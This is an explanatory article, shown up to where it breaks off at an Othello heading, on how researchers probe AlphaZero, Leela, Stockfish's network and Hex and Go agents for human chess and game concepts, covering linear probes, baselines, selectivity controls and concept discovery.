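# Human legibility of concepts learned by superhuman game-playing systems

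## What does it mean to read the concepts of a game-playing network?

The human legibility of a game-playing system is the extent to which people can recognise and understand the ideas behind its moves, and learn the ones that are new to them. It is a topic in interpretability, the branch of artificial intelligence research that examines the insides of neural networks to explain their outputs. Legibility was hardly an issue for early chess programs. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions by features that human experts had written by hand. Later programs taught themselves to play better than any person, and they store what they learned in millions of numbers that nobody chose.

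Board games suit the question well because centuries of written theory record what people know about them, and playing strength is easy to measure. Strength is usually given in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three points out of four.

### AlphaZero's design

The central example is DeepMind's program AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero started from random moves and improved only by playing against itself, a training method called self-play.

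The first of AlphaZero's two parts is a neural network that takes a position and returns a policy and a value. The policy is a probability for each possible move. The value is a forecast of the game's result, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network computes both in a single pass, without trying out any moves.

The second part, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), tries out moves by running hundreds of simulated lines from the current position before AlphaZero plays. At each step of a line, it favors moves with few visits so far, a high policy probability and a high average value in the positions they lead to. When the line reaches the edge of the explored tree, the network evaluates that position, and the search includes the value in the averages along the path. The search visits good moves more often, and in match play AlphaZero chooses the most visited move.

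Training is a loop between the two. AlphaZero plays a game against itself, with 800 simulations before every move. For each position, the search's visit counts give a distribution over moves, $\pi$, and the end of the game gives a result, $z$. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ so that its policy $p$ and value $v$ come closer to these targets, by reducing the quantity

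$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\,\|\theta\|^2 .$$

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second penalises a policy that differs from the search's move probabilities, and the third keeps the parameters small. The network learns part of what the search found, so the next search starts from better estimates. In chess, this cycle ran for 44 million games. The trained program then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a leading chess program of the time, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none.

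The network passes a position through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. Reading the network means finding out what these activations stand for. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines an AlphaZero network whose main body has 20 layers. Each of these layers produces 16,384 activations for a single position, or 256 for each square of the board.

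Three other programs come up repeatedly in this research. Stockfish is an open-source chess engine (a chess-playing program) and generally ranks as the strongest in the world. Version 8 scored positions with handwritten features such as king safety and pawn structure, while current versions use a neural network. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Researchers outside DeepMind mostly work with Leela because DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's trained network. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reported that versions of Leela with a newer network design won several computer tournaments ahead of Stockfish. KataGo is a strong open-source Go program with a policy, a value and the same type of search as AlphaZero.

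### Why self-play makes a clean test

Researchers had found human concepts in neural networks before they looked at AlphaZero. Some image classifiers, for instance, contain single units that respond to mountain tops or to snow. McGrath and colleagues gave two reasons why such findings might not extend to stronger systems. First, the networks had learned from data that people made, and for the classifiers people had also picked the categories, so the human concepts may have come from the data. Second, none of these networks outperformed people, and they may have been readable because they were simple.

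AlphaZero trained without any human games, and with its search it plays at a superhuman level. If its network still contains a human concept, the most likely source is the game itself, because any person or program that learns to win at chess has reason to track whether the king is in danger.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and trained a chess network to predict how Stockfish 16 would rate each legal move. Stockfish 16's evaluation had itself learned from an earlier Stockfish that used human chess heuristics. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) looks for human concepts in this network, and any it finds could have come from the games or from the ratings. Go programs also differ in what they learned from. According to *Learning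 to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from databases of games, and only its successor AlphaGo Zero relied on self-play.

AlphaZero received some human input, which Silver and colleagues listed as the rules, an input and output format that matches the grid of the board, the typical number of legal moves (which sets the amount of random exploration) and a cap on the length of games. The list does not include the relative values of the pieces, such as a queen being worth more than a pawn. The measurement also involved human input, because McGrath and colleagues ran the network on positions from human games and took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8. Measuring this way cannot add a concept to the network, but it does limit the test to the kinds of position that people reach.

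### The network and the search

AlphaZero's superhuman strength comes from both the network and the search. Ruoss and colleagues measured how much each contributes by entering AlphaZero and Leela in a tournament of engines, with and without Monte Carlo tree search. Without search, the policy-only version plays the move with the highest probability, while the value-only version evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the best move.

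| Tournament Elo | Policy only | Value only | With search (400 simulations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

These ratings hold only within that tournament and aren't comparable with human ratings, but the gaps between them are meaningful. Under the Elo formula, AlphaZero's policy without search would be expected to score about two points in a hundred games against the full program.

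No network has been proven to play better than the best humans without search. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, pointed out that the network of Ruoss and colleagues rates 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess but 2299 in the engine tournament, and that no one has tested such networks at the slow time controls of serious chess. They therefore write "master" instead of "grandmaster". *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which studies a recent Leela policy network, uses "grandmaster". Its only record against a known human opponent is five wins in five games against a player rated a little above 2100, which is well below grandmaster level.

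Most interpretability studies examine only the network, without the search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) uses the name "Leela" for the network without its search, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) also studies only the policy network. This choice is reasonable because the network holds everything the system learned, while the search is a procedure that people wrote. McGrath and colleagues describe their target as the "intuitive" aspect of chess play. But leaving out the search weakens any conclusion about superhuman systems. Even a fully readable network might play only as well as a strong amateur or master, with the superhuman margin coming from the search's calculation. Training partly reduces this problem because it moves the policy towards the search's choices, so the network learns some of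 what the search discovers.

### Concepts and linear probes

To a chess player, a concept is an idea, such as king safety, that helps in choosing moves. To look for one inside a network, researchers need a version that a computer can calculate. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the 2021 study, defines a concept as a function that assigns a number to every position. Its simplest example is the bishop pair, for which the function returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts take a range of values. Mobility, for example, scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the opponent's.

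The standard tool for finding such a concept is a linear probe. The researcher collects many positions (up to 100,000 in this study) and records two things for each: the activations of one layer, and the value of the concept. The probe is a weighted sum of the activations,

$$g(z) = w^\top z + b ,$$

and a fitting procedure chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $g(z)$ comes as close as possible to the concept's value. For a yes-or-no concept such as the bishop pair, a further step converts the sum into a probability. The network itself stays unchanged throughout. The researcher then tries the probe on positions that played no part in the fitting. If its predictions are good there, the layer carries the information in an easily accessible form. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, the concept vector, along which the predicted value rises.

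A probe has to be weak to be informative. A powerful one could compute from the locations of the pieces whether a player has the bishop pair, so its success would reveal nothing about the network. Even a weighted sum with 16,384 terms can fit accidental patterns, so McGrath and colleagues added a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. They also ran the same kind of probe on the raw input and on an untrained network with random parameters. Only the improvement over these two baselines counts as something AlphaZero learned.

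### What humans know and what the machine knows

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this limitation with two overlapping circles, H for human knowledge and M for machine knowledge, each including the abilities that come from that knowledge. Probing for human concepts can succeed in the overlap, M∩H. H−M is the knowledge that only people have. People could learn something new from M−H, the knowledge found only in the machine.

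Their example from M−H is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a strong move that surprised Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo first trained on human games, so the move shows that a system can start from human data and still go beyond it.

To search M−H, Schut and colleagues needed a definition of a concept that did not require someone to write a function for it first. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another, helping the second agent do better on new tasks. They still represent each concept as a vector in AlphaZero's activations, but they derive the vector from the lines of play that AlphaZero's search prefers. Theirs is therefore one of the few studies to use both the network and the search.

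The boundary between human and machine knowledge is less clear than the circles show. Schut and colleagues count new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, so a plan made entirely of familiar manoeuvres can fall in M−H if no human would have combined them in that position. It is a matter of judgement whether such a plan is a new concept or an old one in an unexpected place.

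### Four senses of legibility

The statement that people can read a concept in a network is ambiguous between at least four claims, each with its own test:

- The concept is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the activations.
- It is *causally used* if changing its internal representation changes the network's output as expected. A deliberate change of this kind is an intervention.
- It is *teachable* if another agent, human or machine, can acquire it from examples and apply it to new positions.
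- It is *statable* if someone can put it into words, or into a rule, that holds on new positions.

A concept can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Stockfish has a score called imbalance, which rates the mix of pieces on each side. McGrath and colleagues could decode it from AlphaZero's early layers, though it seems to play no direct part in the network's evaluation. A concept can also influence the output without deciding it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes puzzles in which Leela's network represents the winning line, but its last layers override that line in favour of a safer move. Interventions confirm that the representation does influence the output.

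Schut and colleagues give the clearest example of a concept that can be taught but is hard to put into words. In one of their positions, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with the rook (Rxh5), but AlphaZero retreats the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board. The retreat eases the pressure on the black king and gives Black time to reorganise, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues found a concept vector that links this plan to similar ones in other positions. When they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on such examples, it improved on further positions of the same type, so the concept is teachable, at least to a machine. They later tried their concepts on four grandmasters. They describe this concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that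 span the chess board", but warn that any label oversimplifies. A player could not work out from the label alone when to stop attacking and bring the queen back.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) scores verbal explanations of engine moves by whether the chess ideas in them separate good positions from bad ones in continuations that the explainer has not seen. An explanation can do well on this test even if the engine chose its move in an entirely different way.

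## Which human chess concepts are encoded in AlphaZero?

AlphaZero's network encodes many concepts that chess players use, in the limited sense that a linear probe can predict them from its activations. Most of the evidence comes from McGrath and colleagues, who trained AlphaZero from random parameters for a million steps. They saved copies of the network during training and probed every layer of each copy for 209 concepts.

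### The concepts and the positions

Of these concepts, 93 came from Stockfish 8's handwritten functions for material, mobility, king safety, threats, space and other features. Stockfish computed most of them for each side and for the difference between the sides, with separate values for the middlegame and the endgame. McGrath and colleagues focused on the difference, adjusted for the phase of the game, because that value enters Stockfish's total score. They chose Stockfish 8, an old version, because the chess players Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had already compared its style with AlphaZero's in their book *Game Changer*.

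McGrath and colleagues wrote the other 116 concepts themselves. Most are narrower, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once, whether the side to move can capture the opponent's queen, and how many isolated pawns a side has.

These concepts are all simplified versions of what players mean. Stockfish's king safety score, for instance, depends on the number and type of pieces that attack squares around the king and on the pawns that shelter it. A grandmaster may well judge the same king differently, and McGrath and colleagues warn against equating the score with human judgement.

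The positions came from 100,000 human games drawn at random from the ChessBase archive, with duplicates removed. Each numerical concept had 100,000 positions for fitting the probe, 30,000 for choosing its settings and another 30,000 for testing it. For yes-or-no concepts, the positions were balanced so that half the answers were yes. Concepts that occur rarely had fewer positions for fitting, but always at least 50,363. Every copy of the network received the same positions, so a probe's score can change from one copy to the next only because the network changed.

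### Fitting and scoring a probe

Each combination of concept, layer and saved copy has its own probe. Let $z_n$ be the layer's 16,384 activations for position $n$, and $c_n$ the value of the concept there. The fitting procedure looks for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w^\top z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\,\|w\|_1 + \lambda\,|b| .$$

The first term is the average squared error. The second is the penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. For a yes-or-no concept, $c_n$ is 1 or 0, and the weighted sum first passes through the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ to give a probability.

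Numerical concepts receive a score called $r^2$. If $g_m$ is the probe's prediction for test position $m$, and $\bar c$ is the concept's average value, then

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - g_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar c)^2} .$$

Suppose four test positions have mobility scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the probe predicts 1, 2, 3 and 6. Its squared errors add up to 2. Always predicting the average, 3, would give squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. The probe's $r^2$ is therefore $1 - 2/20 = 0.9$. A perfect probe scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

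For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the share of correct answers, minus 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8, and one that is right half the time, as random guessing would be, scores 0.

The baseline on the raw input matters because the input already lists where every piece stands. A weighted sum of the input can count rooks, so a high score for that concept doesn't show that the network learned anything. The network computes every activation from the input, so it can't add information about the position. It can only rearrange that information so that a simple probe can extract it. A rise in $r^2$ from the input to a later layer measures how much more accessible the concept has become to the probe.

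As a further control, McGrath and colleagues replaced the concept with random numbers, and the scores were zero in every layer and at every stage of training. This mainly rules out faults in the method, such as giving a high score to any concept at all. The random numbers for the test positions are unrelated to those used for fitting, so a sound method should score about zero on any network.

### What the network learns, when and where

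McGrath and colleagues display the results in "what–when–where plots", one for each concept. Two axes give the training step and the layer, and the height of the surface gives the probe's score. Each plot includes two baselines, the score for the raw input at layer zero and the score for the untrained network at step zero.

Many of the plots have the same shape. The probe's score stays low in all layers until about 32,000 steps, or 3% of the training. After that, it climbs steeply over the early layers and levels off, typically after layer 10. For example, probes could hardly predict Stockfish's total score early in training, but their $r^2$ began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps onwards it was above 0.75 after 10 layers. An $r^2$ of 0.75 means that the probe's typical error is half the typical spread of Stockfish's scores. This is a close match for a network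 that learned without Stockfish or human games, although the two evaluations still differ considerably.

The scores for checks and queen captures rise gradually over the early layers because each computation inside a layer combines a square's activations only with those of its immediate neighbours. Information about a bishop in one corner therefore takes several layers to reach the opposite corner, and short-range captures become decodable first.

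The mate-threat concept is present when the opponent could give checkmate in one move if the side to move passed. To detect it, the network has to work out the opponent's possible moves and their consequences. The probe's score for this concept rises throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network performs at least one move of look-ahead, meaning that it represents future moves internally, without the external search. Training encourages this because working out some consequences in advance makes the search's choices easier to predict.

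A second training run, from different random parameters, produced very similar plots. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, independently repeated the method on Leela networks with almost the same design as AlphaZero's. They probed 12 stages of training for eight yes-or-no concepts and found results strikingly similar to those for AlphaZero. The networks first came to represent check, and soon afterwards threats to either side's queen. The eight concepts are all fairly simple, so the replication does not cover king safety or Stockfish's total score.

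### Concepts that did not fit

Probes failed on some concepts, a disproportionate share of which involved pawns. For example, the score for the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as their own side's bishop was low even at its peak. Scores for a few other concepts stayed near zero throughout.

The probe may be partly responsible for the low scores on pawn concepts. A position usually has more pawns than any other piece, so a pawn concept may depend on activations for many squares, but the penalty discourages the probe from using many weights. McGrath and colleagues describe a hypothetical network that marks the square of any queen in danger of capture. The network would contain all the information, but a probe with few weights might use only the squares where queens are most often in danger and miss the rest. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.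 Some other concepts had high scores everywhere, including in the raw input, so those scores are not evidence of learning.

The more surprising failures occur in the later layers of well-trained copies of the network, where the probe scores for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance functions fall sharply after peaking in an early layer. The network may use these quantities for an intermediate calculation and then discard them, or it may convert them into a form that a linear probe can't decode. Linear probing can't distinguish between these explanations. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* also reports weaker alignment with human concepts in the deeper layers of another chess network.

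McGrath and colleagues measured material with the beginner's count of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The difference between the two sides' totals becomes easier to decode in deeper layers of the network. Stockfish's material function, which also depends on the position, becomes harder to decode in the late layers after about 100,000 training steps. The network apparently keeps track of the material balance but evaluates it differently from Stockfish, as Sadler and Regan had suspected from AlphaZero's games.

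Most concept scores stop rising around layer 10 of 20, so even the concepts that fit leave the second half of the network largely unexplained. The later layers may be choosing moves or computing features that are not among the 209 concepts.

### What the largest errors had in common

McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score in layer 10 of the fully trained network made its largest 0.05% of errors, about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of them, the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

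The likely cause is that the two programs search differently. When pieces are being exchanged, Stockfish searches further before it evaluates the position, so its evaluation function can ignore a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so the network has to evaluate a position where one queen has been captured and the other is about to be. Encoding the coming capture would help it do this. The probe seems to have detected that encoding, even though it was trained to reproduce Stockfish's score.

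This explanation is a hypothesis based on a dozen positions. In its favour, this was the first combination of concept, layer and copy McGrath and colleagues tried, so they did not search for a striking case. They expect that many errors elsewhere are failures of the probe. But in this case, people could identify a difference between the network and the human-made function just by looking at the positions.

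### Predicting the value output from concepts

The probes show what is in the activations, but not how a concept relates to the network's verdict on a position. To study that relation, McGrath and colleagues left the activations aside and tried to predict the value output from the concepts themselves. Their model was

$$\hat v = \tanh\left(w^\top c + b\right),$$

where $c$ is a list of concept values for the position and $\tanh$ squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the same range as the value. They fitted the weights by minimising the absolute difference between $\hat v$ and AlphaZero's actual value over 100,000 positions, and repeated this for the saved copies.

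In one version, the list contained only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives each piece's value in pawns. After 128,000 steps, these values were close to those in chess books, although AlphaZero's designers had not supplied piece values.

Another version used six of Stockfish's functions, rescaled to make their weights comparable. Material and space had measurable weights by 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, but their weights grew substantially only from 32,000 steps on, when the probes' scores also rose sharply. The weight for imbalance stayed close to zero. Later in training, material became less important, while king safety and other subtler concepts became more important. The 2021 version of the study listed space among the late concepts, but the 2022 version,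 which averages over three training runs, lists it among the earliest. Material comes first in both, so its position is more certain than the order of the other concepts.

These weights show which concepts are associated with a high value, but it would take an intervention to establish that the network calculates its value from those concepts.

Games between the copies suggest a similar order. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, reviewed them before he saw the other results. The copy from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the copy from 16,000 steps, and Kramnik attributed this to the earlier copy's crude estimates of what pieces are worth. Among later copies, he thought the main difference was in king safety, especially in judging which attacks would succeed.

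Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To check, McGrath and colleagues had copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training play from ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. The differences favour Kramnik's idea, but they are small, and the team calls the evidence circumstantial.

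### Patterns found without a list of concepts

To look beyond their list, McGrath and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that splits activations into recurring patterns without any labels. In each layer, the method looks for 36 patterns, called factors, and describes each square's activations as a sum of them:

$$\hat Z \approx \Omega F .$$

Each row of $\hat Z$ holds one square's 256 activations, $F$ holds the factors, and $\Omega$ holds the amount of each factor on each square. No entry may be negative, so factors can only add together. Each factor's amounts form an 8 × 8 map that a person can lay over the board and compare with the position.

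Some maps were easy to read. One factor in the first layer marked diagonal moves of up to three squares, and comparable factors in later layers covered longer moves. This fits the gradual rise in the probes' scores for captures. A factor in the third layer appeared to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help in calculating exchanges. Another highlighted promising moves, such as capturing an undefended queen.

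The 20 layers have 36 factors each, 720 in total, and most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. Interpretations of the clear factors also depend on people looking at sample positions. McGrath and colleagues say that an interpretation is definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input and checks how the factor changes.

An activation in the same place can represent different things in different layers. McGrath and colleagues compared single activations with the placement of pieces in 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. One activation for the square e4 responded to opposing central pawns in all 20 layers. In the first layer, another responded to an opposing bishop in the centre, but by the last layer it responded to a knight on c3 attacking e4.

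### Did AlphaZero repeat the history of human openings?

If AlphaZero arrived at human concepts by itself, it might also have discovered openings in the same order as people. McGrath and colleagues compared its policy with five centuries of recorded games. They measured the variety of White's first moves by entropy, which is 0 bits if everyone plays the same move and 4.32 bits if all 20 legal moves are equally common.

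| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 0.33 bits (1400–1800) | 1.87 bits (top players, end of the 20th century) |
| AlphaZero's policy | 4.32 bits (untrained) | 2.86 bits (after 1 million steps) |

Human players began with a strong preference for 1. e4, the advance of the king's pawn, and gradually accepted alternatives, whereas AlphaZero began by giving all moves about the same probability and gradually dropped the bad ones. McGrath and colleagues do not claim to know why these preferences changed in different ways. It may be because the human records come mainly from fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's include its early, weak play. The evidence for the early human preference also comes from only 135 games.

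AlphaZero adopted the standard openings quickly. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, the combined probability of four common replies to 1. e4 rose from 20% to 80%. This overlaps with the period when many concepts became decodable, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed a basic sense of material and mobility before it could recognise a good opening. The timing is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

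Separate training runs also produced different opening preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, Black's main choices on the third move are a6 and Nf6, the Berlin Defence. After a million steps, two runs gave the Berlin probabilities of 93% and 89%, and two others gave a6 probabilities of 89% and 86%. Players now rate the two moves about equal, but they long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. The concept plots barely changed between runs, even though this preference reversed. Chess seems to push a learner towards certain concepts while allowing several good ways to open.

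### The same concepts in Stockfish's neural network

For a time, Stockfish included both its handwritten evaluation and a small neural network that played better. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) examines how well the handwritten concepts describe this network in version 14.1. The comparison can show how much of a stronger evaluation the older human concepts capture, but not which concepts arise from the game alone, because the network was not trained by self-play starting from random moves.

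They computed both evaluations for 100,000 positions from a dataset generated by Leela. The best weighted sum of the handwritten concepts explained less than half of the variation in the neural network's evaluation. They then estimated each concept's contribution, called its Shapley value, by averaging how much $r^2$ rises when the concept is added to different combinations of the others.

| Concept | Neural network | Handwritten evaluation |
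|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (lowers the score in endgames that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |

Material comes first in both evaluations, as it did in AlphaZero's training. King safety contributes less than a quarter as much to the neural network's evaluation as to the handwritten one. The ranking is more reliable than the exact values. The neural network's shares for all 13 concepts add up to about 0.75, which conflicts with the statement that the concepts explain less than half of the variation.

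Pálsson and Björnsson also fitted linear probes to the network's input and to its first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to decode after that layer, so the network learns to represent them. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) reports the highest score for material and the lowest for threats and king safety. Stockfish's threats function had also been relatively hard to decode from AlphaZero, although narrower concepts such as a possible queen capture were easy. The scores are not comparable between the studies, which used different positions and weight penalties.

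To interpret the low score for king safety, Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the handwritten function and the neural network favoured opposite sides. The handwritten function often overestimated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, while the network's evaluation was more realistic. They concluded that the network has its own, better way of evaluating king safety, and that the handwritten formula has no clear counterpart in it. If they are right, a probe can score poorly even when the network represents the human idea well, because the formula captures that idea poorly.

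Pálsson and Björnsson found that their neural network's evaluation took account of forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote without any search, although the network has no policy output and never learned to predict moves. They read McGrath and colleagues as attributing AlphaZero's similar look-ahead abilities to learning a policy and a value together, but their result shows that a network can acquire such abilities just by learning to evaluate positions.

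## Does a successful probe show that the network uses the concept people mean?

A probe that predicts king safety from AlphaZero's activations shows that the activations and the concept are statistically related. The conclusion that AlphaZero uses king safety in choosing moves rests on four further assumptions:

- The network has made the information easier to extract than it was in the input.
- The probe reads the concept from the activations and does not compute it from other information there.
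- The probe tracks king safety and not something that usually accompanies it.
- The network's moves depend on the information.

McGrath and colleagues used baselines to guard against crediting the network with information already available in the input, and simple probes to guard against the probe computing the concept itself. Other researchers have tested all four assumptions in Hex, Othello and Go, where some concepts are easier to isolate than in chess.

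### Separating the network's work from the probe's

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. Pieces never move or leave the board, so players need to recognise when the opponent can't stop two separate pieces from being connected. The simplest case is the bridge, in which two pieces share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the owner can connect the pieces by filling the other.

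In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed an open-source AlphaZero agent for nine concepts that Hex guides teach, including the bridge. The agent plays Hex on a 9 × 9 board. As Black, the side that wins with perfect play, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size.

For each concept, the team generated about 2,500 boards. Where the concept was to be absent, they moved its pieces to random cells, so that a probe could not succeed just by counting pieces. They also needed to know how much of a probe's success came from the probe itself. For this they chose a random rearrangement of the cells, applied it to every board, ran the network on the shuffled boards and trained new probes to predict whether the original board had contained the concept. The difference between the two results is the concept's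 selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real boards} - \text{accuracy on shuffled boards} .$$

A shuffled board carries the same information as the original, but its pieces no longer form patterns that matter in Hex. A linear probe on the raw input should do equally well on original and shuffled boards, because the shuffle only changes the order of the numbers it adds up. A gap in probe accuracy at a later layer therefore has to come from the network, which has learned to process real boards.

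The control changed the conclusion for some concepts. Probes easily detected two patterns involving ladders, which are forced sequences of moves along an edge, but selectivity was low. Lovering and colleagues suggest that these patterns have few possible configurations, so a probe can learn them without relying much on what the network has learned. Selectivity was high for most of the other connecting patterns and lower for concepts about cells not worth filling. However, the shuffled boards used in the control are unlike anything in the agent's training, so part of the measured selectivity could reflect disordered activations, regardless of the concept.

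The best layer for decoding a concept depended on its role in the position. Probes decoded a pattern best in the final layers if it was already connected to the board's edges, so that using it would win the game, and best in the middle layers if it stood alone and could help only later. The same was true of smaller networks with two and four layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the immediately winning patterns require information from more of the board, or that they sit near the output because they directly determine the next move. They see a similar order in the AlphaZero chess results, but the parallel is loose because the simple count of material, a long-term matter, became easier to decode in deeper layers there.

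### Comparing probes with behaviour

Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the agent uses the concepts when it plays. For each of the seven connecting patterns, they built 100 boards on which the agent would lose unless it answered the opponent's threats with the moves the pattern requires. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven patterns to win.

The agent could have passed these tests through a general habit of blocking winning chains, since the opponent was about to complete one on every board. The team replies that the agent would still need the pattern to block, and that pass rates differed between patterns, which suggests that the pattern mattered. They concede that these differences were small. They also did not check whether the agent plays badly on the boards where its representation of a pattern is wrong, so the link between the probes and the behaviour remains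 a correlation.

Failures are ambiguous too. A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whichever player fills it, and beginners learn not to waste moves on one. At the end of training, the agent still filled dead cells in 25% of the tests. But its training rewards a win however long it takes, so a wasted move does no harm when the win is certain. From one such position, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. It may therefore distinguish dead cells and still fill them. The probes also scored lower on this concept, which fits a simpler explanation, that training does little to make the network represent a concept that matters to people but doesn't affect the result.

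Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the search or the network acquires a concept first. About halfway through training, the full agent with search began to pass more tests, and the policy output did so later. Behaviour also began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. They conclude that the search discovers concepts and that training then moves them into the network.

This order makes sense, because a search can find a forced win by trying moves, even if the network does not recognise the pattern. But the search procedure does not change during training, so if it passes more tests later on, the network that guides it must have improved in a way the probes did not yet detect. The agent's scores for the correct moves support this reading, since they began to rise relative to its scores for other moves well before the agent reliably chose the correct ones. The study shows that search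 makes a concept usable before the network encodes it clearly, but not that search does this without the network's help.

### Correlated stand-ins in Go commentary

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, took their concepts from players' words instead of formulas. They collected 10,000 Go games with move-by-move comments by volunteer reviewers, and used the 9,524 games on full-size boards, which have 458,182 comments. For each position, a linear probe predicted from a network's activations whether the comment contained a given Go term. They chose the 30 most common terms and added 60 ordinary English words as controls.

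They probed two policy networks. One was trained to imitate moves from 228,000 games and played at the level of a good amateur. The other belonged to ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program trained by reinforcement learning in the manner of AlphaGo Zero. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random position whose comment contains the word above a random position whose comment does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

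| Word | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fuseki (the opening) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| "Opponents" (a control word) | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari (a threat to capture on the next move) | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Cut (a move that separates two groups) | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Force (to require an immediate answer) | 0.58 | 0.58 |

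Go terms were significantly easier to predict than control words overall, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained one. But the control word "opponents" scored higher than most Go terms, though neither network is likely to have a concept that matches it. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that the word correlates with certain Go concepts and that the probe detects those. Similarly, a probe could do well on a real Go term such as "fuseki" by detecting that the board has few stones.

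The low scores are hard to interpret as well. Reviewers often leave out an atari because everyone can see it, and they mention possibilities that never occur in the game. The probe therefore has to predict what a reviewer will mention rather than what is on the board. When Tomlin and colleagues instead defined cuts, eyes, ladders and walls by rules, the average scores were 0.96 and 0.98, against 0.68 and 0.70 for words. The rule-based patterns were easiest to decode in early layers and the words in later ones. They take this as a sign that the later layers contain abstractions like those in human commentary. It could also be that reviewers comment on what matters for the next move, which the layers nearest the output have to represent.

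Across all the words, the two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, despite the large difference in playing strength. How well a probe can predict these words therefore barely reflects what makes ELF OpenGo superhuman. The study does not claim that either network uses the concepts.

### The choice of vocabulary in Othello

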